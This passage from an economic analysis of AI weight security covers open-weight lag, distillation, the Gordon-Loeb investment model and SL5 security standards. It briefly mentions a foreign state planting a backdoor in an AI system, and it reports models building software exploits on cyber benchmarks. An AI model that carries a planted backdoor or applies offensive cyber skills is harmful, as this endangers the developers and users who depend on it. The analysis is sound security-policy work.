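| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Release of the model | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | Mid-October, at least eight weeks after the model appeared | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models also lag in visual and spatial reasoning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

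A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which CAISI (2026) published in July, compared results directly and gave no lag. One part tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The best closed models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none. On the 32-step range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. These results were preliminary, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability was based on the V8 test alone.

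In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic had first announced this ability in its own Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it competes with Z.ai and the paper criticises the Chinese model's weak safeguards. The paper reports that the two models have a similar kind of ability, but Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's cyber index, five points more than GLM-5.3.

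### Models that nobody outside has seen

Most of these measurements count from a closed model's public release. But the developer has the weights earlier, and a thief could too. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. They assume, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026. If so, Anthropic waited 114 days before releasing the closely related Claude Fable 5.

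Adding this delay increases Amazon Ergo's lag behind Fable 5 from 175 days, counted from Fable's release, to 289 days, counted from mid-February. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because of unreleased models and because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

Both problems mean the published lag understates how long a developer has an ability to itself. But a model earns nothing from customers while it is only being tested internally, so the longer period matters more for what a thief could do with the weights than for the sales the developer would lose.

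### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which opened the era of reasoning models in September 2024. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues say began the current era of AI agents. The researchers conclude that the time halves with each era.

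The pattern is based on three eras and depends on which model is counted as the first in each. For example, GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to surpass GPT-5.2. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than keeping up with the frontier, which has advanced by then.

Other measurements differ on whether the lag is shrinking. In cybersecurity, AISI found that it had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four. On the 17 public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards. In Mozilla's data, the length of tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued,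 open-weight models would take the lead within a year, but a company that catches up by copying can't expect to keep the same pace once there is no better model to copy.

### Catching up by distillation

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two of its Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Distillation is one possible explanation for how such companies stay within months of the frontier. A company can distil a rival's model without having its weights, by buying access to the rival's service, sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

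Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the computing power needed to train a model several-fold, though probably not tenfold. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, they reached a given score on a mathematics benchmark with a small fraction of the usual computing power. On a test of PhD-level science, the saving was only several-fold. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the methods used.

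Distillation needs surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. At $25 per million output tokens, the highest flagship price in spring 2026, 100 billion tokens would cost $2.5 million, compared with RAND's figure of $78 million for training GPT-4. The full cost of distillation is higher, because the buyer also has to pay for a capable model to train on those tokens.

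Distillation also has limits. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, while a copy of nearly the same working size scored 62.1% and the smallest copy scored 33.8%. Their mathematics scores were much closer, at 97.3%, 94.3% and 83.9%, so a distilled model can score close to the original on one benchmark and far below it on another. To reason well across many kinds of task, a follower's model still has to learn by trial and error. A developer can also keep its best model private or sell it only to customers it trusts, which leaves followers with no answers to collect.

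The quality of distilled models became a political question in 2026. In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House said that they do not match the originals' full performance and appear comparable only on selected benchmarks. The next day, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at writing attacks than on general benchmarks. That is plausible, because a company can copy only the answers a service gives, and American developers block many requests for attacks. But GLM-5.3's later success means that followers can acquire this skill too, by distillation or other means.

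Distillation is probably only part of the explanation. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which gives an investor's view, also credits the Chinese companies with excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong models of their own. Epoch AI points out that ideas spread when researchers change jobs or reconstruct a method from public information. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1's release, although OpenAI had published little about how it worked.

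### What a rival would still gain by stealing

A company tempted to steal a competitor's weights has to compare them with safer alternatives. It can download an open-weight model for free. It can also distil the competitor's model, which violates the competitor's terms of use but is much less risky than breaking into its network. Sequoia Capital describes a third route, in which Chinese companies allegedly extract abilities from American models and release them in open-weight models, which Western companies then lawfully train on. These Western companies get some of the benefit of the American models without breaking any agreement.

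Each of these routes lowers the value of theft, because the thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best substitute, and only until the substitute catches up. Suppose a stolen model would earn a rival $20 million a month more than the best open-weight model. If open-weight models took six months to catch up, a theft on release day would be worth at most $120 million. If the rival needed two of those months to extract and deploy the weights, the theft would be worth $80 million. With the same delay and a three-month lag, it would be worth $20 million. The risk of a lawsuit and the difficulty of selling a product whose origin the rival cannot explain would reduce the value further.

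The substitutes for stealing weights are weakest when a model is unreleased. It has no public service to distil, and open-weight models may take most of a year to match it. Stolen weights can also make distillation easier, because a company with its own copy can generate as many answers as it likes without paying the developer's prices or risking a blocked account. A theft could therefore still be worthwhile for a rival that wants to train its own model, even after the stolen model is no longer commercially competitive.

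### How much open-weight rivals speed the fall

The lag gives some support to the second step of the argument. Within about half a year of a model's release, models that are free to download match most of its general abilities, and customers do use them. By August 2026, Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for others, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March.

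Open-weight models usually catch up with a leading model only after its developer has released a successor. OpenAI replaced its leading model every three months or less in 2026, and by most measures the open-weight lag was longer than that. Open-weight models therefore take income mainly from the older models that a developer still sells.

The leading companies have also grown despite the short lag. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since May 2025, during the era when, by their measure, open-weight models caught up fastest.

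The second step also depends on companies continuing to release their best models openly. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but has since moved towards closed ones, though it says it will eventually publish versions of its newer models. Alibaba seems to be moving the same way, while Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success. If the strongest open-weight developers stopped publishing, the lag would grow by a day every day, and closed models would lose value mainly because of competition from other closed models.

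## How the expected loss sets a security budget

Step 3 of the argument is that developers spend on security in proportion to what they stand to lose. Developers don't publish their security budgets, so outsiders can't check this directly. Economic theory can still show what a company would spend if it cared only about its own money. The standard model comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002).

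### The Gordon-Loeb model

The model describes a company deciding how much extra to spend on protecting one set of information. It uses four quantities:

- v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra.
- L is the cost of a breach, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all.
- z is the extra spending.
- S(z,v) is the chance that an attack still succeeds after the company has spent z.

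A company that spends nothing extra expects to lose v times L. Spending z lowers the expected loss to S(z,v) times L, so the net benefit is:

net benefit = [v − S(z,v)] · L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each further dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it. The company should therefore keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. To find that point they needed a formula for S, and one of the two they studied was:

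S(z,v) = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β

Here α and β measure how much protection the money buys. Setting the derivative of the net benefit to zero gives αβvL ÷ (αz + 1)^(β+1) = 1, and solving for z gives the best budget:

z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] ÷ α

If αβvL is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save less than a dollar. Above that threshold, the budget grows with the loss, but not in proportion to it. When β is 1, the budget depends on the square root of the loss, so quadrupling a large loss only about doubles the budget. Step 3 is right that a smaller loss justifies less spending, but wrong about how much less.

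In Gordon and Loeb's other formula, S = v^(αz+1), v is the chance that an attack succeeds without extra security spending, S is the chance after spending z, and α measures how effective the spending is. Under this formula, very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. In one example with a potential loss of $400,000, the company should spend nothing extra if v is below about 10% or above about 70%. A developer that thinks a determined state would almost certainly get in may therefore conclude that a moderate budget would be wasted, which is a reason for low spending unrelated to depreciation.

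### The 37% limit

With either formula, the best budget is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. For the first formula, the exact maximum share is (β/(β+1))^(β+1), which is 25% when β is 1 and approaches 37% as β grows. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit applies to other formulas.

Gordon and Loeb's limit on security spending, about 37% of the expected loss, does not hold for every function relating spending to the probability of a breach. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* assumes that a finite sum b buys complete security. For any smaller sum z, the probability of a breach is S = v(1 − z/b)^k, where v is the probability with no spending and k sets how quickly spending reduces it. The best budget can then reach almost 50% of the expected loss. When Willemson also relaxed a technical condition on the smoothness of the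 curve, the best budget came close to 100%.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) reports that later proofs showed the 37% limit holds whenever S is log-convex, meaning that no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. In Willemson's example, that percentage rises as spending approaches b. Defences against states may follow the same pattern, because an attacker can go around incomplete ones. The 37% figure is therefore an unsafe rule for model weights.

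### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a model earns a gross profit of $500 million a month at launch, roughly what Epoch AI's estimates imply for GPT-5, and that this profit halves every four months. At launch, the model's total future gross profit is $500 million × 4 ÷ ln 2, or about $2.9 billion. Eight months later, a quarter of that remains, about $720 million.

Suppose also that someone is certain to attack, and that a theft costs the developer 10% of the remaining profit. L is then $289 million at launch and $72 million after eight months. Let v be 0.4, β be 1 and α be 0.1 per million dollars. With these values, the first $10 million of spending halves the chance of theft, from 40% to 20%. Halving it again takes another $20 million, and a third halving takes $40 million more.

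At launch, the best budget in millions of dollars is (√(0.1 × 0.4 × 289) − 1) ÷ 0.1, or about 24. The table repeats the calculation for older models and for three sizes of social loss.

| Loss counted | Size of loss | Best spending | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's, at launch | $289 million | $24 million | 12% |
| Developer's, after four months | $144 million | $14 million | 17% |
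| Developer's, after eight months | $72 million | $7 million | 24% |
| Everyone's | $1 billion | $53 million | 6% |
| Everyone's | $10 billion | $190 million | 2% |
| Everyone's | $100 billion | $622 million | 0.6% |

Depreciation cuts the developer's best security budget by about 70% in eight months. After about 14 months, the loss drops below $25 million and the best budget is zero. If only the company's own loss counts, a short commercial life does weaken the case for guarding the weights, and a company that spends nothing extra to protect an old model is not careless with its shareholders' money.

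### Adding the losses of other people

The difference between the private and the social loss affects the budget much more. A social loss of $10 billion justifies spending $190 million, which is eight times the developer's best budget at launch and 27 times its best budget eight months later.

If the developer spends only $24 million, the chance of theft is 12% and society's expected loss is nearly $1.2 billion. Another $166 million of spending would reduce the expected loss to $200 million. Society would gain almost six dollars for each extra dollar spent, but most of that gain would go to people other than the developer.

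Depreciation would not close the gap between the developer's security budget and the socially best one, even if the social loss fell as fast as the profit. After eight months, a $10 billion loss would have shrunk to $2.5 billion, which would still justify spending $90 million. That is 13 times the developer's $7 million, a larger ratio than at launch. The socially best budget would take more than 20 months to fall to the $24 million that the developer would choose on launch day. Depreciation would justify the developer's budget only if the social loss were small from the start or fell much faster than the profit.

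In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with Lucyshyn and Zhou, extended the model to include damage to others. Their main result, as reported in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021), is that the upper limit on worthwhile spending exceeds the company's entire expected loss once the damage to others reaches about 172% of that loss. This follows from the 37% limit, because the combined loss is then about 2.72 times the company's own, and 37% of that is roughly equal to the company's own loss.

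In the worked example, the developer's expected loss at launch is 40% of $289 million, or $115 million. If it spent the $190 million that a $10 billion social loss justifies, it would be worse off even if the money prevented theft altogether. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) describes the general problem, which is that companies rationally underinvest in security when they do not bear the full cost of attacks.

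Governments have dealt with the same problem in other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven sets of American security rules, covering industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that created the rules believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection, so they used penalties and rewards to change companies' incentives to invest in security.

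In this example, a penalty for losing the weights would have to add about $9.7 billion to the cost of a theft to make the developer choose a budget of $190 million. That is more than three times what the model will ever earn. A developer might not be able to pay the penalty, and would escape it if nobody discovered the theft. A rule requiring certain protections would cost the developer only the $190 million.

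### How much a theft costs the developer

Of all the assumptions in the example, the 10% is among the hardest to defend. Changing it gives these budgets:

| Share of remaining profit lost | Best spending at launch | Best spending after eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.7 million | Nothing |
| 5% | $14 million | $2 million |
| 10% | $24 million | $7 million |
| 25% | $44 million | $17 million |
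| 50% | $66 million | $28 million |
| 100% | $97 million | $44 million |

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, supports the high end. It argues that the trained model is many AI companies' entire product, and that a competitor who stole it could serve it at negligible extra cost and wipe out the original company's advantage. This probably overstates the danger to a large developer. As Ord pointed out, a thief still has to pay to run the model. The developer also keeps its own copy, its brand and its existing contracts. Even a total loss would justify a security budget of only $97 million at launch, about half of what a $10 billion social loss justifies.

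The share of remaining profit that a developer should expect to lose from a theft depends on the thief. A 10% share could mean a one-in-five chance that the thief sells access to the model and takes half of that profit. A state that runs its copy in secret does not compete for customers, so the developer would lose only what it spends on investigating and repairing the breach, plus any customers who leave if they hear about it. If that comes to 1% of the remaining profit, the best security budget is under $1 million at launch and zero within a month. The developer may therefore lose the least money to the attackers that are most expensive to stop.

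In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives a similar example involving sabotage. A foreign state could plant a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war without hurting the company's profits in peacetime.

A state might still cause a large private loss by giving the weights to domestic companies that compete with the developer. The developer's own use of its models could also become more valuable than its sales. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect this as companies come close to fully automating AI research. A rival that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own research. The developer could then lose far more than 10% of $2.9 billion, and the loss would not shrink just because customers had moved to a newer model.

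### Attackers who keep trying

Gordon and Loeb treat the chance of an attack as fixed and consider only one threat. Ebel and Mitra let the attacker choose how many times to try. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of y attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − s)^y

An attacker gains G from a success and pays c for each attempt, which succeeds with probability s. If s is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G), a rational attacker will not attack, because an attempt costs more than its expected gain. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of getting s that low the price of deterrence.

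To apply their formulas to the worked example, suppose each attempt costs $5 million and a criminal could make $100 million from the weights. If the developer did nothing, the criminal would keep trying and have about a 90% chance of succeeding. To deter the criminal, the developer must reduce s to 4.9%, which costs $72 million. This is three times the $24 million from the simpler model, but worth paying to avoid a loss of $289 million. After eight months, if the criminal's gain has also fallen to a quarter of its original value, deterrence costs only $12 million.

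Now suppose a state values the weights at $1 billion, which is the largest budget Thiergart and colleagues assume for the attackers SL5 must stop. The developer would have to get s below 0.5%, which would cost about $790 million, far more than it would lose from a theft. A $24 million budget would only lower the state's chance of success from 99% to 96%, with the state making about 26 attempts instead of nine.

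The developer should therefore spend nothing on stopping this attacker, even on launch day, when the model is worth the most. If the social loss is $10 billion, society should spend the full $790 million. In general, Ebel and Mitra find that a company should spend more than the Gordon-Loeb model suggests, but they show that the best choice can switch abruptly between full deterrence, partial protection and no protection.

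In this example the developer spends nothing on stopping the state at any point in the model's life, so depreciation cannot be the reason.

### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows the values of v or α for a frontier developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there are no cases from which to estimate the odds. The choice of α has a large effect on the budget. If security spending were a tenth as effective, so that halving the chance of theft took $100 million instead of $10 million, the developer's best budget at launch would fall from $24 million to $7 million. The budget for a $10 billion social loss would rise from $190 million to about $530 million, so the gap between the two budgets widens as attackers become harder to stop.

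The formula also counts only money spent directly on security, not the losses that occur when security makes a system harder to use. Gordon and Loeb remark that a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground would be perfectly secure and completely inaccessible. Security measures can similarly slow an AI developer's work. If they delayed the launch in the example by one week while rivals kept to their schedules, the developer would lose about $110 million in profit, more than four times its best security budget. This gives a rough figure for Brundage's point about short leads.

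Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and catastrophic losses from their model because they assumed a company that cares only about its average loss. Such a company would be indifferent between losing $1 billion for certain and a 1% chance of losing $100 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, so the $622 million budget for a $100 billion loss is probably too low.

The one-period model assumes the company buys all its security again each period. Krutilla and colleagues instead let equipment, software and trained staff last, but lose some value each year. Their formula divides the expected loss by r + δ, where r is the return the company could earn elsewhere and δ is the rate at which the security assets wear out. Suppose the $115 million expected loss recurred every year, with r at 5% and δ at 20%. The company should then own about $58 million of security assets, at a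 yearly cost of roughly $14 million. This is more than twice the protection it would buy under the one-period model, at a lower yearly cost. A single ageing AI model does not produce a steady yearly loss, though a developer that keeps releasing new ones might face one.

Attacks also tend to come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a flaw in widely used software. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models this by letting each attack temporarily raise the chance of another. Under this model, a company does better if it increases spending when attacks begin than if it follows a fixed plan. The model fits stolen weights less well than ordinary breaches, because it treats every successful attack as causing a new loss of the same average size. A second theft of the same weights would usually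 do less damage than the first, and the commercial loss would shrink as the AI model aged.

### When small sums buy nothing

In the worked example, every extra dollar improves security a little, but protection against the most capable states may require a very large minimum investment. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The example's formula implies that $622 million would reduce the chance of theft to 0.6%, which is far too optimistic for an attack by one of those states.

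Suppose that no security measure under $20 billion would help, but a $20 billion facility would cut the chance of theft from 40% to 4%. The facility would be worth building only if a theft would cost more than about $56 billion. A social loss of $10 billion would not justify it, but a loss of $100 billion would, because the facility would prevent $36 billion of expected loss. The developer would never build it to protect this one model, since the model's remaining profit is only $2.9 billion even at launch.

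The threshold may be lower, because Nevo's figure is for whole facilities. Developers would have to build data centres anyway, so the extra cost of securing them should be smaller. Cheaper partial steps may also exist. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, developers could already use proven technology to build very secure facilities for running finished models. These would have limited outside connections, fixed software and little physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergencies and pilot projects rather than for general use.

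Construction time also makes it hard to budget for one model at a time. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They warn that this requires planning the buildings and hardware years in advance. If a facility took three years to finish, a model whose profit halved every four months would have less than $6 million left to earn when the facility opened.

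## Whether a developer guards one model or a succession of them

A developer would build a secure data centre for a succession of models, so the project can make sense even if it takes three years and each model leads for only four months. The same building, vetted staff and rules on who may access the weights protect each new model in turn. A budget based on one model's remaining earnings therefore leaves out most of what the defences will protect.

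### Fifteen models behind one set of defences

A security system that lasts five years covers fifteen models if each leads for four months. At OpenAI's pace in 2026, with a new version every three months or less, it would cover at least twenty.

In the worked example, a model has $2.9 billion of gross profit left to earn at launch, and that amount halves every four months. With no successor, it shrinks towards zero. If an equally valuable model arrives every four months, the leading model's remaining profit repeatedly falls from $2.9 billion to $1.4 billion and then returns to $2.9 billion. The developer has as much to lose after five years as it had at the start, and the fifteen models together earn about $43 billion.

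The same arithmetic applies to the imagined $20 billion facility, which would cut the chance of theft from 40% to 4%. For one model, it was worth building only if a theft would cost more than about $56 billion. If someone tries to steal each of fifteen models, that threshold falls to about $3.7 billion per theft. At a social loss of $10 billion per theft, the facility would prevent $54 billion of expected loss, well above its price.

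The developer still has little reason to pay for the facility. If each theft costs the developer 10% of a model's profit, the facility saves about $1.6 billion over five years, less than a tenth of its price. Even if each theft wiped out all of a model's profit, the saving would be under $16 billion, still less than the price.

Growth could change that result. If each model earned 10% more than the one before, the fifteen would earn nearly 32 times as much as the first. A developer that feared losing everything would then save $33 billion and should build the facility, but one that expected to lose 10% would save only $3.3 billion. Counting the whole succession greatly strengthens society's case for SL5 but helps the developer's much less, because most of the loss still falls on other people.

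### Thieves who stay

A thief is left with an outdated model only if they cannot get a newer one. An intruder who keeps access to the developer's systems can take each new model as it appears, and would collect three in a year.

State attackers can spend years on a single operation. Under RAND's definitions, reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency is comparable to 100 specialists working for a year on up to $10 million. A top-priority operation is comparable to 1,000 people working for several years on up to $1 billion. Several successors would replace any one model before an operation that long was finished, so the attackers have to target the company rather than a particular model.

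Attackers can also spread their costs over successive models. A $1 billion operation that yielded fifteen models would cost about $67 million per model, less than RAND's figure of $78 million for training GPT-4.

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, argued in a February 2024 talk that victims never detect most attacks by states. His evidence is that most targets in leaked records from the US National Security Agency do not appear in public reports of break-ins. This shows that the public seldom hears of such attacks, but some victims may have detected them and kept quiet.

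An intruder who stays also risks being discovered. Attackers often rely on flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. If a defender notices the attack, the maker can fix the flaw, and Ladish says that finding another costs millions of dollars. If the developer has a one-in-five chance of discovering the intruder during each model's time in the lead, the intruder will last for about five models on average. Doubling that chance halves the average to two and a half, so better monitoring protects future models even when it comes too late for the current one.

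### What the developer pays once and what it keeps paying

Security is cheaper per model for a developer with a succession of models only if the developer can pay for it once and use it for every model. The draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 gives no prices or service lives, but its requirements suggest roughly how often a developer would have to pay to meet each one.

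| How long the spending lasts | Examples from the draft |
|---|---|
| Many years | Windowless buildings with radio shielding, double-door entrances, alarmed cable conduits |
| One generation of chips | AI chips that block the host computer from their memory, encrypt traffic between chips and run only approved code |
| About a year | New background checks, every 13 months for the most trusted staff and every 18 months for the least; renewed access agreements |
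| No lasting value | Monitoring of staff, two cleared people present in secure areas at all times, testing of code, screening of incoming data |

One of the longer-lasting measures is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the isolated area that holds the weights. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights out would take about 116 days, nearly all of the four months for which the model leads. A short commercial life therefore makes this defence more effective against a thief who wants to sell access, because the model would be outdated by the time it could be sold. A state that wanted the model for its own use might be willing to wait.

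The limit works only while the weights are much larger than the answers that need to leave the area, and the developer would have to reset it for models of different sizes.

Recurring costs are much harder to spread across models. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he warned that his estimate was not well calibrated. If the company has to spend that share every year, having more models does not reduce it. OpenAI spent about $11 billion developing and running GPT-5. A third of that is about $3.7 billion, almost twice the gross profit OpenAI made during the model's four months in the lead.

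Slower research is also a recurring cost. The draft standard bans programmers from writing and running code interactively in the areas that hold the weights. They must test all code and have it cryptographically signed before it runs there, although they can experiment more freely elsewhere on the secure network. In the worked example, delaying a launch by a week costs the developer about $110 million. Delaying each of fifteen models by a week would cost $1.65 billion, slightly more than the facility saves a developer that expects to lose 10% of its profit to a theft.

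Ladish expected companies' own incentives to take them to SL3, and some perhaps to SL4, but not to SL5. His reasons were that SL5 is difficult and expensive, and that competitors who didn't pay for it would gain an advantage. He did not mention the short commercial life of models.

### Protection that arrives after the model has gone

Someone who considers each model separately can reply that the best protection takes too long to build. Ladish cited a suggestion in RAND's interim report that some of the research needed for SL5 could take as long as five years, though he did not know whether this was right. If it did, a company that started on the day it launched a model would have replaced that model and fourteen successors before it finished, so it could not achieve SL5 in time for the first model, however much it spent.

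Even a company that had prepared in advance might be too late, because the draft standard aims for a six-month switch to SL5, and GPT-5 held the lead for less than six months.

The defences also become outdated. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current AI chips do not meet all the requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a protected part of the host computer's processor to isolate their memory and check their code. Chipmakers have to design the missing features into a chip before they manufacture it, so developers must request them years ahead. *AI Security Priorities* proposes specialised hardware to protect weights, but a developer would probably have to replace that hardware as its AI chips changed.

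Some replacement is deliberate. For protection against standard state operations, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list short hardware lives with compulsory replacement dates.

These points raise the cost per model, but the facility's cost is still spread over several models. If the $20 billion facility lasted only two years after completion, it would cover six models and be worth building if a theft would cost at least about $9.3 billion, which is less than the $10 billion social loss in the example. Two years is also a pessimistic assumption, since the buildings would outlast several generations of chips.

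The delay is better seen as a reason to decide early, because a developer that waits until it has a model worth protecting will probably have replaced that model before the defences are ready. The draft standard therefore starts with the items that take longest to prepare. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed to the draft, which suggests that the companies take the planning seriously but does not commit either of them to building anything.

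### What a developer carries over to the next model

A new model replaces the old weights, but the developer can reuse much of the code, training data and know-how that produced them. The draft SL5 standard covers research and software as well as weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect algorithmic insights, such as new model architectures and ways to train a finished model further or run it more cheaply. Unlike stolen weights, which can be used at once, a stolen insight has to be built into a model first, but it can then improve several generations of models. For example, a rival that stole reinforcement learning from human feedback (a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers) before its publication would not have gained a working model, but could have made every later language model it trained more useful.

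Stealing the leader's training methods could save a rival a lot of money. The RAND researchers cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods were sixteen months out of date would need four times as much computing power as the leader. If the leader could train a model for $100 million, the rival would have to spend $400 million, so stealing all the missing methods would save it $300 million on that training run. This is an upper limit, because some of the methods would be public and the rival might discover others itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate the value of any particular insight.

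They also stress that a stolen insight is useful only to someone who has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, or who can sell it to someone who does. A small criminal group would usually gain more from the weights.

Insights also lose their value, some within weeks and others perhaps only after years, depending on how soon a better method appears or a competitor finds the same one. The quick spread of reasoning models after o1 showed that even an important discovery may not stay exclusive for long.

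Insights are harder to guard than weights because people need to know them to do their jobs. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but an insight may be in code, documents, slides and researchers' memories. Some of the most valuable insights are simple enough to explain in a conversation, which a limit on how fast data leaves a building can't prevent. The RAND team consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal insights. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

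At the highest level of protection, staff could not work on the insights remotely, their travel would be restricted, and some might have to live on site. Companies might need government help with some of the measures for the top two levels.

Large training datasets are easier to protect because they can stay on guarded servers. Code falls in between, since nobody can memorise a training system of tens of thousands of lines, but researchers often keep copies on their own computers.

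Because insights carry over from one model to the next, the developer has a stronger reason to protect the whole company, and storing the weights securely is not enough to do that. A well-equipped rival that cannot get the weights may try to steal the insights instead. A developer worried mainly about attackers who cannot train their own models could reasonably put more effort into protecting the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses the fourth security level for its weights and only the second for its insights. Guarding the weights also protects some of the insights, because a thief can learn about a developer's methods by studying its model.

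### How other industries protect short-lived products

If a short commercial life justified weak protection, makers of other short-lived products should protect them weakly too. Video games are a good test, because many earn most of their money soon after release. According to heise online's *Games*, the economist William Volckmann studied 86 PC games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. All used Denuvo, which blocks pirated copies until hackers break it.

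Volckmann found that neither a game's price nor its user ratings explained how quickly hackers broke the protection. He therefore treated the timing as random and used it to estimate how much piracy cost the publishers. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives the results:

| When hackers broke the protection | Loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| In the week of release | About 20% |
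| After six weeks | About 5% |
| After twelve weeks | Almost nothing |

Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, especially because it can cause technical problems and players dislike it. TweakTown's *Piracy can reduce sales revenues by 20%* reports that many publishers remove it some months after release.

These results support dropping protection once a product has made most of its money, but not weakening it at launch, when a break-in costs the most. An AI developer that copied the game publishers would guard each new model closely and relax protection of older ones. Since it releases a new model every few months, it would always have at least one that needed strong protection. It also could not build and dismantle a secure data centre every four months, the way a publisher can buy Denuvo for one game and remove it later.

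Manufacturers have a different way of profiting from inventions, which is to reach the market before anyone can copy them. Economists call this advantage lead time. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, used a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial research labs to compare it with other methods. The managers estimated the share of their inventions that each method had protected effectively:

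| Inventions | Secrecy | Lead time | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new products | 51% | 53% | 35% |
| Computers | 44% | 61% | 41% |
| Semiconductors | 60% | 53% | 27% |
| All new manufacturing processes | 51% | 38% | 23% |

Computer makers relied mainly on lead time, which fits the idea that a company in a fast-moving industry can protect itself by staying ahead. But most firms combined several methods, and across all new products the difference between lead time and secrecy was too small to be statistically significant. Secrecy had also become more important. Among 33 industries compared, the number where it was one of the top two methods of protecting products rose from zero in 1983 to 24 in 1994. Firms preferred lead time and secrecy to patents, but the survey gives little sign that lead time makes secrecy unnecessary.

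The figures are a limited guide to spending. They count inventions without weighting them by value, so a method that protected only a tenth of a firm's inventions might have protected most of its profit. Secrecy was also cheap, unlike SL5. One communications equipment manufacturer told Cohen and colleagues that an advantage of secrecy "is it is cheap".

Game publishers can drop their protection after a few months, but manufacturers keep secrets for longer. This is largely because a stolen manufacturing process can improve every product that a rival makes with it, while a pirated game is of little help in making the sequel. The managers clearly preferred secrecy to other ways of protecting processes.

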